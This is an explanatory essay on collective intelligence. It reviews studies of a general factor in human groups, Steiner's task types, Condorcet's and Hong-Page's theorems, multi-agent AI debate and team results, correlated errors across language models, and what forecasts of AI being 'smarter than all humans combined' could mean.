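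In the pooled data, how the group worked together predicted c best, followed by members' individual skill and the group's composition. *Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) explains that the measure of working together covered how well members' contributions matched their skills and how well they coordinated. This result is more useful than the original finding about speaking turns because it suggests a mechanism. A group that gives the arithmetic to its best mathematician will do better than an equally clever group that doesn't, and matching work to skill in this way should help on many kinds of task.

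The pooled analysis is large but not independent. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that all 22 studies came from the team that proposed c and used that team's online test battery. About half were unpublished. Including unpublished studies is good practice because it stops a team from counting only its successes, but the analysis left out other researchers' studies, most of which had reached different conclusions.

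### Effort and members' own abilities

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six of the early samples. They found that the general factor explained little of the variance in many of the tasks, and argued that two statistical artifacts might have inflated even that small share.

Differences in effort alone could make groups' scores on different tasks correlate. Suppose those scores are uncorrelated among groups that try, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores two standard deviations lower on every task. Every pair of tasks would then correlate at about 0.26, which is close to what Woolley and colleagues found.

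The other arises because groups consist of individuals. If a group's score on each task were the average of what its members would score alone, and people joined groups at random, group scores would correlate across tasks exactly as strongly as individual scores do. A factor would appear even if the members never spoke to one another, and it would be only their average g.

In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the data support neither explanation and that Credé and Howardson had misinterpreted some of the evidence. Janssens and colleagues report that Woolley, Kim and Malone also said Credé and Howardson had misunderstood how the tasks were scored, and that the assumptions in their simulation didn't match most of the tasks.

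The original data support the reply on the second artifact. If c were only the members' average g, it should correlate strongly with their average IQ, even with some measurement error. Five tasks that correlate at 0.28 give a score with a reliability of about 0.66. If the IQ test had a reliability of 0.8, a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.7. Woolley and colleagues found 0.15 across their 192 groups, and allowing for sampling error raises that to about 0.3 at most. In their data, c was therefore something other than the members' measured IQ. It could still have been effort, but it isn't obvious that effort should count as an artifact, because a group that reliably gets its members to try is a better group for most practical purposes.

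### When members' IQ explains nearly everything

The psychologists Bates and Gupta got the opposite result in 2017, in three studies of 26, 40 and 40 groups in Britain and India. They also found a large first factor, but members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, compared with about 2% in the 2010 data (a correlation of 0.15). When they combined two of their studies and modelled the latent variables, the share was "indistinguishable from 100%". Social sensitivity had no effect on the group factor.

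The choice of tasks probably explains part of the contrast. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) note that Bates and Gupta used tasks already known to measure individual g well, such as filling in missing letters and solving abstract puzzles. Some of these correlated at up to 0.80. A group working on an IQ test may succeed mainly because one member knows the answer, while coordination could matter more on a shopping trip with a budget and a deadline.

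That can't be the whole explanation, because Woolley and colleagues also gave their groups abstract puzzles. In the first study, the groups' scores on those puzzles correlated at 0.19 with their members' average on an individual test of the same kind, which is surprisingly low. Rowe and colleagues describe an experiment by Imbimbo and colleagues in which 550 high-school students did half of a set of such puzzles alone and the other half in groups of five. The students' individual chances of choosing the right answer were strongly related to their groups' chances under a majority vote. Woolley and colleagues' first study had only 40 groups, so the 0.19 may be an unlucky estimate, and the true figure could be as high as 0.47.

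### Online groups

If c depends on reading faces and sharing the conversation, it might disappear when people can't see or hear one another. Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not as smart as we think*, tested this with 86 groups of three to five people who communicated by text chat. The groups brainstormed, chose between alternatives, negotiated a shared plan and did a longer task that combined all three.

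In *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017), Barlow and Dennis report that they found no general factor. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no combination of three or more tasks produced a single factor. With 86 groups, an average that low would be very unlikely if the true average were 0.28.

They also gave the four tasks to 91 people working alone. Those scores did produce a general factor, which correlated at 0.32 with a standard intelligence test. So the tasks could detect general ability in individuals, but whatever made individual scores correlate did not carry over to the groups. This is evidence against c, and equally against the theory that a group's results simply follow from its members' g.

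Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found c in groups that communicated only by text. It accounted for 41% of the variance among 36 online groups and 49% among 32 face-to-face groups. This conflicts with Barlow and Dennis's later conclusion that c is an ability to work well face to face. The eyes test predicted c equally well in both settings, which is odd for a test of reading faces unless it also measures a more general skill at working out what others think.

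The conflict is more likely due to the two teams' different tasks than to text chat, which both teams used. Rowe and colleagues criticise Barlow and Dennis's battery for having few tasks and little evidence that those tasks measure anything reliably. For example, the longer task was supposed to combine the other three, but it correlated with them at only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.15.

### Tasks with and without right answers

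Graf-Drasch and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile these results. They compared the published studies and, according to Rowe, Hattie and Munro's summary, found a collective intelligence factor only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical reasoning. Groups' performance on ill-structured tasks, which involve planning, creativity or conflicting interests, depended on several separate factors. A group that is good at one kind of puzzle will tend to be good at another, but its puzzle scores are a poor guide to how well it negotiates.

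This fits with Bates and Gupta finding a strong factor and Barlow and Dennis finding none. It would also limit the uses of c, because much of the work organisations give to teams has no right answer.

Graf, Gimpel and Barlow's *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence in Teams*, an early version of the analysis, gave a more extreme result. It pooled 13 studies with 745 teams and sorted the tasks into five types. The average correlation between types was close to zero. The analysis found three factors of similar size, for generating ideas, resolving conflicts and carrying out instructions. The largest accounted for only 17% of the variance.

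Graf and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with those of the original studies. Rowe and colleagues counted the correlations in 12 samples, nearly all of which were also in Graf and colleagues' pool. Of 171 correlations, 163 were positive, and their distribution implies an average of about 0.25. The results differ partly because Graf and colleagues counted only correlations between different types of task, which excludes those between similar puzzles. But the first study, in 2010, used varied tasks and still had an average of 0.28. The statistical adjustments for how the teams communicated may have removed much of the remaining correlation. It is plausible that the common factor, c, is weaker on ill-structured tasks, but the claim that there is no common factor depends heavily on the method.

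A better comparison needs a more detailed description of the tasks than "well-structured" and "ill-structured". *The Task Space* rates 102 tasks from research on teams along many dimensions, which lets researchers measure how similar two tasks are. They could then check whether groups' scores on two tasks correlate less as the tasks become less alike.

### Two meta-analyses and no winner

Rowe and colleagues asked whether c or members' IQ better predicts group performance. In their first meta-analysis, which covered 857 groups, c correlated with criterion tasks at 0.26, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.40. In their second, which covered only five samples and 366 groups, members' average IQ correlated with criterion tasks at 0.06, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.20.

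Taken at face value, the newer studies show that c predicts group performance much better than members' average IQ does. Rowe and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, partly because of a much larger body of older research. Three earlier meta-analyses, which did not involve c, give an average correlation of 0.28 between members' average IQ and group performance. If that figure is right, IQ and c are about equally good predictors. The newer studies may have made IQ look weaker than it is, for example because of their small samples or unusual tasks.

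The samples in the review were small, with a median of 58 groups. A study needs about 114 groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26, and only 4 of the 19 samples had that many. Forming 114 groups of four takes 456 people, which helps explain why so few researchers have done it.

The comparison between c and IQ also favoured c. The researchers measured c by watching a group work together, then measured the same group's performance on a criterion task, sometimes in the same session and sometimes weeks or months later. A member who dominated the first tasks would probably dominate the criterion task too. They measured IQ by testing each person alone on different material. A fairer test would give people the same tasks alone and in groups, and record how much each member contributed. Averaging the members' IQs also loses information. A group with IQs of 130, 115 and 100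 has the same average as one with 116, 115 and 114, but the two may work very differently.

The review also found a worrying split between research teams. Every attempt to find c by Woolley and her collaborators succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least in part. Some of these failures were only partial, since Bates and Gupta did find a large first factor. But only one of the studies that correlated c with a criterion task was independent. This was Rowe's own thesis, which found a correlation of 0.10 across 29 groups on an exercise about surviving on the moon. That sample is too small to confirm or contradict the overall figure of 0.26.

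Rowe and colleagues conclude that the case against c is not firmly established, but that nobody should choose teams based on c yet. They think any general factor in groups more plausibly comes from the members' own g, combined in some way that a simple average does not capture.

### From one factor to several

Research on c has recently moved from a single factor to a more complicated structure, as research on g did after Spearman. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students at an Australian university in 29 groups and found that two factors, resembling Cattell's fluid and crystallised intelligence, fitted the data better than one. Individual and collective measures both predicted the students' marks on group assignments, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.47, so neither had a clear advantage. However, two of the five group tests were vocabulary tests, which would be likely to form a factor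 of their own, as Spearman's two Latin tests did.

The proponents of c have also revised their model. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the 1,356 groups from the 2021 study and now favour a hierarchy in which collective intelligence emerges from collective memory, attention and reasoning. This model fitted best in established groups, whose members had time to learn who knows what and how to divide their attention.

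The new model keeps a general factor at the top, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one. But it comes from the same data, and a more flexible model usually fits better. The result for established groups suggests that a group's abilities change as its members get used to one another. A c score from strangers who met an hour earlier may therefore be a poor guide to the abilities of a team that has worked together for years.

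Rowe and colleagues excluded simulated agents, such as those in a 2016 study by Chmait and colleagues, because their review was about people. Teams of AI agents would allow a cleaner test than teams of people. Researchers could build many teams from copies of the same model and change only the rules for sharing information and dividing work. The members would then be equally able, so if some teams did better on every task, the cause would have to be how they were organised. Researchers could also keep the rules fixed and change the model. If the choice of model explained nearly all the differences between teams, that would support the view that a group's general ability comes from its members.

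### Why c is not a total

If Woolley and her collaborators are right that c depends mainly on how members work together, two groups whose members have the same IQs could have very different c scores because the members share the conversation in only one of them. No formula that uses only the members' IQs could then predict both scores correctly.

If Bates and Gupta are right, c reflects the members' average IQ rather than their total. When a fourth person with an IQ of 110 joins three others with IQs of 110, the total rises from 330 to 440, but the average stays at 110. The group's c score would therefore not rise, even though the larger group may get more done.

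Scores on c can't be added together because c, like IQ, only measures position relative to a population. In the first 2010 study, the average group scored 0 and the scores ranged from −2.67 to 1.56. The population consists of groups of two to six people doing short tasks. None of these studies measured how ability grows from a group of five to a company of 5,000 or to eight billion people.

The c factor also does not measure whether working in a group helps. Janssens and colleagues distinguish research on c from research on synergy, which compares a group with its members working alone. If every group lost 20 points on every task because its members got in one another's way, the correlations between tasks would not change. Researchers would find the same c factor even if every group did worse than its best member.

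## How the abilities of many minds combine

How much a group gains from an extra member depends on the task. In *Group Processes and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner sorted tasks by how members' work combines into the group's result. In an additive task, such as clearing snow, the result is the sum of what everyone does. In a disjunctive task, such as solving a riddle, one right answer is enough, so a group can do as well as its best member. In a conjunctive task, such as climbing a mountain roped together, everyone has to succeed, so the weakest member sets the limit.

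### The same members under four rules

Suppose each member of a group has a 60% chance of success, independently of the others. The table covers Steiner's three kinds of task, plus majority voting.

| Rule | 1 member | 11 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: average number of successes | 0.6 | 6.6 | 60.6 |
| Disjunctive: chance that at least one succeeds | 60% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |
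| Majority: chance that more than half succeed | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| Conjunctive: chance that all succeed | 60% | 0.4% | almost 0% |

The members are equally able in every row, so no total of their scores could predict all four results.

In a disjunctive task, where one success is enough, many weak solvers can match a strong one. If 100 solvers each have an independent 1% chance, at least one succeeds 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so together they match a single solver with a 63% chance. But the number of weak solvers needed changes with the problem. If a harder problem leaves the strong solver with a 10% chance and each weak one with 0.01%, about 1,050 weak solvers are needed.

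A conjunctive task succeeds only if every step does, so extra steps only add ways to fail. A task with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Making one step perfect raises that only to 39%. Having three people do every step and follow the majority would help more. If their mistakes were independent, each step would succeed 97% of the time and the whole task 75%.

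The disjunctive rule also assumes that a group recognises a right answer when somebody finds it. Groups do this well on some logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. According to *Making better decisions in groups*, 10 to 20% of individuals get it right, compared with about 70% of groups. If five people each had a 20% chance, at least one would be right 67% of the time. A 70% success rate therefore suggests that groups of about five adopt the right answer nearly every time a member has it, or sometimes work it out together.

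When an answer is hard to prove right, a group member who has found it may fail to persuade the others. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems of this kind.

A group can also outscore its best member by combining what its members already know. On a 100-question test, if one student knows the answers to questions 1 to 60 and another knows 41 to 100, each scores 60% alone, but together they can score 100%. In 1989 Larry Michaelsen and colleagues reported that 215 of 222 student groups outscored their best member on course tests.

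### Losses from coordination

Steiner treated such figures as a group's potential. Its actual output is that potential minus "process losses", which come from poor coordination and weaker motivation. The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann had found both kinds of loss in people pulling on a rope together, who each pulled less hard than when alone.

As a group grows, coordination can quickly take up more of each person's time because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends one hour talking with each colleague. Five people then have 180 hours between them for other work, twenty have 420, and forty-one have none.

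Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom, for example by having everyone report to a manager. Groups can also work without discussion. Members can solve the problem independently and keep the best solution, or work in sequence, each improving on the previous person's solution. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) found that which method worked better depended on the members' skill and the problem's complexity.

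### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. His theorem assumes that a group votes between two options, one of which is right, and that every voter has the same independent chance, p, of choosing it. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. Adding voters lowers that chance if p is below one half, so a single voter is then more reliable than any larger group.

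If 101 voters decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A large electorate can therefore be almost certain to get one question right and another wrong, even if the voters' average ability differs only modestly between the two.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because people read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes. Suppose n judges estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The same precision would come from this many independent judges:

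n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, a hundred judges provide as much information as 9.2 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as 9.9. Adding more judges never raises the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/ρ, which is 10.

Correlation between voters limits the accuracy of a majority vote in a similar way. Suppose the share of voters who are right varies from question to question and averages 60%, and whether one voter is right has a correlation of 0.1 with whether another is. In a standard model of such variation, the majority of a thousand voters is right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time.

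### The Hong-Page theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns how many people to ask, while a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page concerns whom to choose. Hong and Page summarised their result as "diversity trumps ability". *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes the model behind it, in which group members take turns searching for the highest-valued solution. Each member follows a fixed search rule and starts from the previous member's best solution.

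The theorem has these conditions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution, and running the same solver twice in a row achieves nothing more than running it once.
- Every solver, working alone, sometimes stops short of the best solution.
- Whenever a group is at any other solution, at least one solver in the full pool can move on from it.
- One solver has a higher average result than all the others.

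Under these conditions, for some group sizes, a random group outperforms an equally large group of the best individuals from a larger random draw.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), explains the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and solver 1 is the best. Fifty throws select a random group, which has a better than 99.9% chance of including all six solvers. A group with all six always reaches the best solution, because some member can improve on any other solution. Another 10,000 throws produce a pool with well over a thousand copies of solver 1, so the best fifty are all copies of that solver and stop wherever a single copy would.

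Thompson objects that the theorem only compares a group that contains everyone to a group made up of copies of one member. Page had applied it to choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants, but employers can't hire many copies of the best applicant. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. The theorem needs the further condition that no two solutions have the same value.

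Hong and Page ran a simulation in which ten solvers chosen at random from 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but doubted that diversity was the cause. Groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson attributed the random groups' success to randomness, which often improves search algorithms.

Page replied to Thompson, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) answered with further counterexamples and its own theorem, "ability trumps diversity", built on similar assumptions. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson defends the more modest conclusion that the model shows picking the best individuals is not the right strategy for every conceivable task, although a relay coach should pick the fastest runners.

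That defence is sound, and later work helps identify the tasks it applies to. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that experts tend to search in similar ways, so they get stuck in similar places. Random groups are more varied if the problem is rugged enough (it has many peaks where a search can get stuck) and there are many possible search methods. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* likewise finds that the result depends on how random the problem is.

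Evidence from people is mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity mattered more than ability for guessing the number of marbles in a jar, but not for solving an abstract statistical problem. Although the theorem gives no general reason to prefer diverse groups, it gives a clear case in which a member's contribution depends on who else is in the group, since a second copy of the best solver adds nothing.

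### Repeated attempts by one AI model

Hong and Page's identical solvers resemble software more than people. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a second attempt at a question can succeed where the first failed. If a computer can check the answers, as with many programming tasks, the disjunctive rule applies. Otherwise, a common method is to generate several answers and take the most frequent one.

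Researchers have also tried having copies of a model debate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies, reports one study's results for 14 model-benchmark pairs. On average, single answers were right 67.0% of the time, votes over five answers 74.7%, and debates among five agents 71.5%. Debate was more accurate than a single answer, but less accurate than a vote taken before any debate.

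Much of this research has the same problem. In the audit, a team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared or reversed when it was compared with several separate attempts by one model.

Debate also takes a lot of compute, because every agent has to read the others' answers. Suppose five agents answer a question, read the other four answers and then answer again. If the question and each answer are equally long, this takes as much compute as 20 separate attempts, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula.

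A simple model shows why debate can make good agents less accurate. Suppose that in each round 30% of the agents with wrong answers switch to the right one, while 10% of those with right answers switch to a wrong one. The break-even point is 75% accuracy, so after one round a group that starts at 60% rises to 66%, but a group that starts at 80% falls to 78%.

Discussion helps more when agents start with different evidence. Suppose three agents each see one randomly chosen digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum of all three is odd. An agent alone can only guess, and two who share their digits still can only guess, but all three together always know. The first two digits are worth nothing without the third, so the value of the evidence is not the sum of the values of its parts either.

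Agents don't necessarily use evidence well when it is divided among them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the clues to a four-option problem among agents running an openly available model, and after debating, the agents did worse than random guessing.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so using them does not fully solve the problem of identical copies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

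Shared mistakes can change the result of a vote. Suppose 40% of models get a question right. The right answer wins if the other 60% divide equally among three wrong options, because each of those gets only 20%, but it loses if they all choose the same wrong option.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures don't apply to current ones. But if the pattern holds, combining several leading models will help less as they improve.

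Using one model to check another has the same weakness. If both make the same mistake, the checker marks the wrong answer as right, and the disjunctive rule fails because the group can't tell which attempts succeeded. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models acting as judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves.

They also simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If all 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly what five or six independent firms would produce. Some of the agreement between firms may be justified, because some applicants are better suited to the job. Some of it also arose because firms drew the same model.

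### Teams of agents on parallel and sequential tasks

AI agents, which act in steps and use tools, can also divide up a task instead of each attempting all of it. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In the first kind, a lead agent directed the others. In the second, the agents debated as equals, and the third combined these two arrangements. In the fourth, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without a vote. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less to work with.

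| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative, so +81% in financial analysis means a rise from 35% to 63%. Averaged over all the results, teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

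The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences in which each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents and used much of its budget on messages. Only the crafting agent was necessary.

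Kim, Gu and colleagues found that larger teams needed disproportionately more messages. In the formula they fitted to their results, going from three agents to six roughly triples the number of turns. When they tried teams of up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven.

They also concluded that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This agrees with the debate example, but the exact threshold is doubtful. On the office tasks, single agents succeeded 63% of the time, and the best kind of team still did slightly better. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakened once they accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Their main finding, that teams help most when the work can be divided, is more convincing because the records of individual attempts show how it happens.

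All the models in this comparison date from 2025. Results from 2026 still disagree about whether teams are worth their cost:

- *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) improved a single agent's success rate by 9.7 points and a team's by 11.2, a difference well within chance. Even with two to three times as much computing, the team only tied.
- *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that teams were more efficient than single agents when each method used its best settings. The best method had models read several earlier answers and write a combined one.
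- *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the least text per agent with about eight agents. Total use kept rising as teams grew, so this is a finding about cost and doesn't show that eight agents build the best software.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the theoretical arguments for and against dividing work among agents. A team loses information whenever one agent summarises its work for another. The proofs that a single agent is better rely on this loss, but they also assume that the agent's accuracy at each step doesn't depend on how much material it has to keep in view. If long tasks make a single agent less accurate, dividing them can be worth the lost information.

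The paper describes a team that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. To finish such a task even half the time, an agent could fail at no more than about one step in 1.4 million. Voting can provide this reliability. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being wrong and nine independent attempts vote on every step, all million steps succeed 99% of the time.

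That calculation depends heavily on the voters making their errors independently. If they all make the same mistake on one step in a million, on average, the chance of finishing drops to about 37%. Adding more voters would not help, because they would make the same mistake.

### What counts as one mind

Comparing one mind with many requires a way to count minds. The count is usually obvious for people, but an AI developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once, give each its own memory and tools, and let them exchange messages.

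Researchers disagree about when several copies of a model count as a team rather than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues define a single agent as one loop of reasoning controlled by one running copy of a model, even if it uses tools or checks its own work. They count several copies as a team even if the copies work separately and a program joins their outputs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts copies as a team only if at least one of them can read another's output. Five copies that answer separately and then vote are therefore five agents under the first definition and one under the second.

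An agent's score also depends on what counts as part of the agent. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that this required a special test setup. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

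The two setups differ in what the model can carry from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write and loses its hidden reasoning. The adapted setup also keeps the hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations.

The difference can be much larger than 30 points. With OpenAI's reasoning effort setting on low, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that an even earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games after similar changes.

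Neither score is the model's true ability. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same simple interface. The adapted setup better indicates what users will get from a product with these memory features. It also seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players can remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next.

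A score can also include the contribution of tools. In another test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools. People might also have done better with a computer.

Even with an agreed boundary, how much copies can do together depends on more than their number. A thousand copies that each read a different document can do the work of a thousand readers. If they all judge the same document and their errors correlate at 0.1, their combined judgments are about as informative as those of ten independent judges. If they always give the same answer, their judgments are only as informative as one copy's.

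## What "smarter than all humans combined" can mean

In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the chatbot Grok, predicted that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in around five years. He also expected it to be "far greater" than that sum within ten, according to the transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He has made similar predictions since at least 2024.

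| Date | What AI would do | When |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Be "smarter than all humans combined" | By 2029 |
| October 2024 | Do "what all humans can do combined" | About 2028 or 2029 |
| January 2026 | "Exceed the intelligence of all humans combined" | By 2030 |
| January 2026 | Be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" | 2030 or 2031 |
| July 2026 | Exceed "the sum of human intelligence" | About 2031 |

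FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes the first version, a post on X. Fortune (2024) reported the second from a conference in Saudi Arabia, and Fortune (2026) reported the third. The fourth comes from a World Economic Forum transcript of a conversation in Davos. Over a little more than two years, the predicted date has moved back by about two years, so it has stayed four or five years away.

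Musk has also given dates for an easier milestone, AI that is smarter than any single human. In March 2024 he predicted it for 2025, and at Davos he predicted it for the end of 2026 or 2027. It is hard to say whether either forecast was wrong, because he didn't specify a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in November 2026 that models were already smarter than top scientists (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human*).

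The differences in wording in the table also matter. A "sum" suggests adding up scores, "collectively" suggests people working together, and "what all humans can do" suggests counting the work they get done.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used more careful terms in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished three forms of superintelligence, none of which requires adding up intelligence to define. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

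### Adding up scores

The most literal way to test Musk's July claim would be to give everyone a score, add the scores and compare the total with an AI model's score. IQ and capability index scores can't be meaningfully added, because both scales have an arbitrary zero.

Suppose researchers scored people on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the average person got 130, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight billion people would have a total of 1.04 trillion points. The best model's score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate one model would need about 74 billion years to reach the human total. But if Epoch AI shifted the scale so that 130 became zero, the human total would be zero, and every model better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would already have passed it.

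We could count each running copy of a model separately, as we count each person. Eight billion copies of a model that scored the same as the average person would then match humanity's total, wherever the scale's zero was. But this total is mostly a headcount, and a company could raise it by buying more chips without improving its model. No test result could show that AI had passed the sum of human scores, so if the forecast refers to this sum, we can't put a date on it.

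### Counting computation and words

Computing power does add up, since two identical chips can perform twice as many operations per second as one. Musk sometimes describes AI in these terms. In the July interview, he said that leadership in digital intelligence is determined by how much computing power and electricity a country has, and how many chips.

A comparison with people also needs an estimate of the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance. The methods it reviewed mostly gave figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

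Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The table shows when AI chips would match eight billion brains if that growth continued.

| Operations per second in one brain | AI chips as a share of all brains, end of 2025 | Chips match brains |
|---|---|---|
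| 10¹³ | 20% | 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.2% | 2032 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.002% | 2037 |

Musk's date of 2031 is near the middle of this range. Altman made a bolder claim in February 2026, when he said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). If "intellectual capacity" means computation, and growth stays at 2.6-fold a year, he would be right only if a brain performs fewer than about 35 trillion operations per second. That figure is towards the low end of Carlsmith's range, but within it.

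This comparison is well defined once we choose a figure for the brain's computing power, but it measures the amount of computation, not the quality of the thinking. The same chips can run an excellent model or a useless one. The result also depends on which operation we count. A modern phone can do more than a trillion sums a second, while all humans combined would do eight billion if each person did one a second.

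Counting output instead of computation gives another date, although producing more words than humanity would not by itself make AI smarter. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) per second if they all ran a model similar to Kimi K2.6. Matthias Mehl and colleagues found in 2007 that students spoke about 16,000 words a day. If everyone talks that much, humanity speaks about 2 billion tokens per second, so AI may already be able to produce more words than people speak. With capacity more than tripling each year, even the low estimate would pass 2 billion in the first half of 2027.

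Totals also don't distinguish many minds from one fast mind. A thousand people and one mind 1,000 times as fast would both finish a thousand unrelated problems in a day if each problem takes a person a day. But if the task is a proof with 1,000 one-day steps, each of which depends on the one before, the people would need 1,000 days and the fast mind would need one. A speed superintelligence could therefore do things that a crowd with the same total output couldn't.

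### Beating the best person at every task

Right after the five-year prediction, Musk gave a different standard, saying that there wouldn't be "anything that AI can't do better than humans", except perhaps being human. An evaluator would take a list of tasks, find the best person at each one and check whether the AI does better, without having to add anything up. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would probably meet this standard.

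The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses a similar standard. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. "All humans" most naturally means each human separately here, but it could also mean people working together.

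The comparison is well defined for any fixed list of tasks but not for every possible task, since Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can beat another in every computable environment. The word "essentially" in the statement allows for some exceptions, but people could reasonably disagree about how many.

AI hasn't met this standard yet. Models outscore scientists on multiple-choice questions in the scientists' own fields, but they did badly when METR asked them to design AI evaluations. Some forecasters expect the remaining gaps to close soon. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

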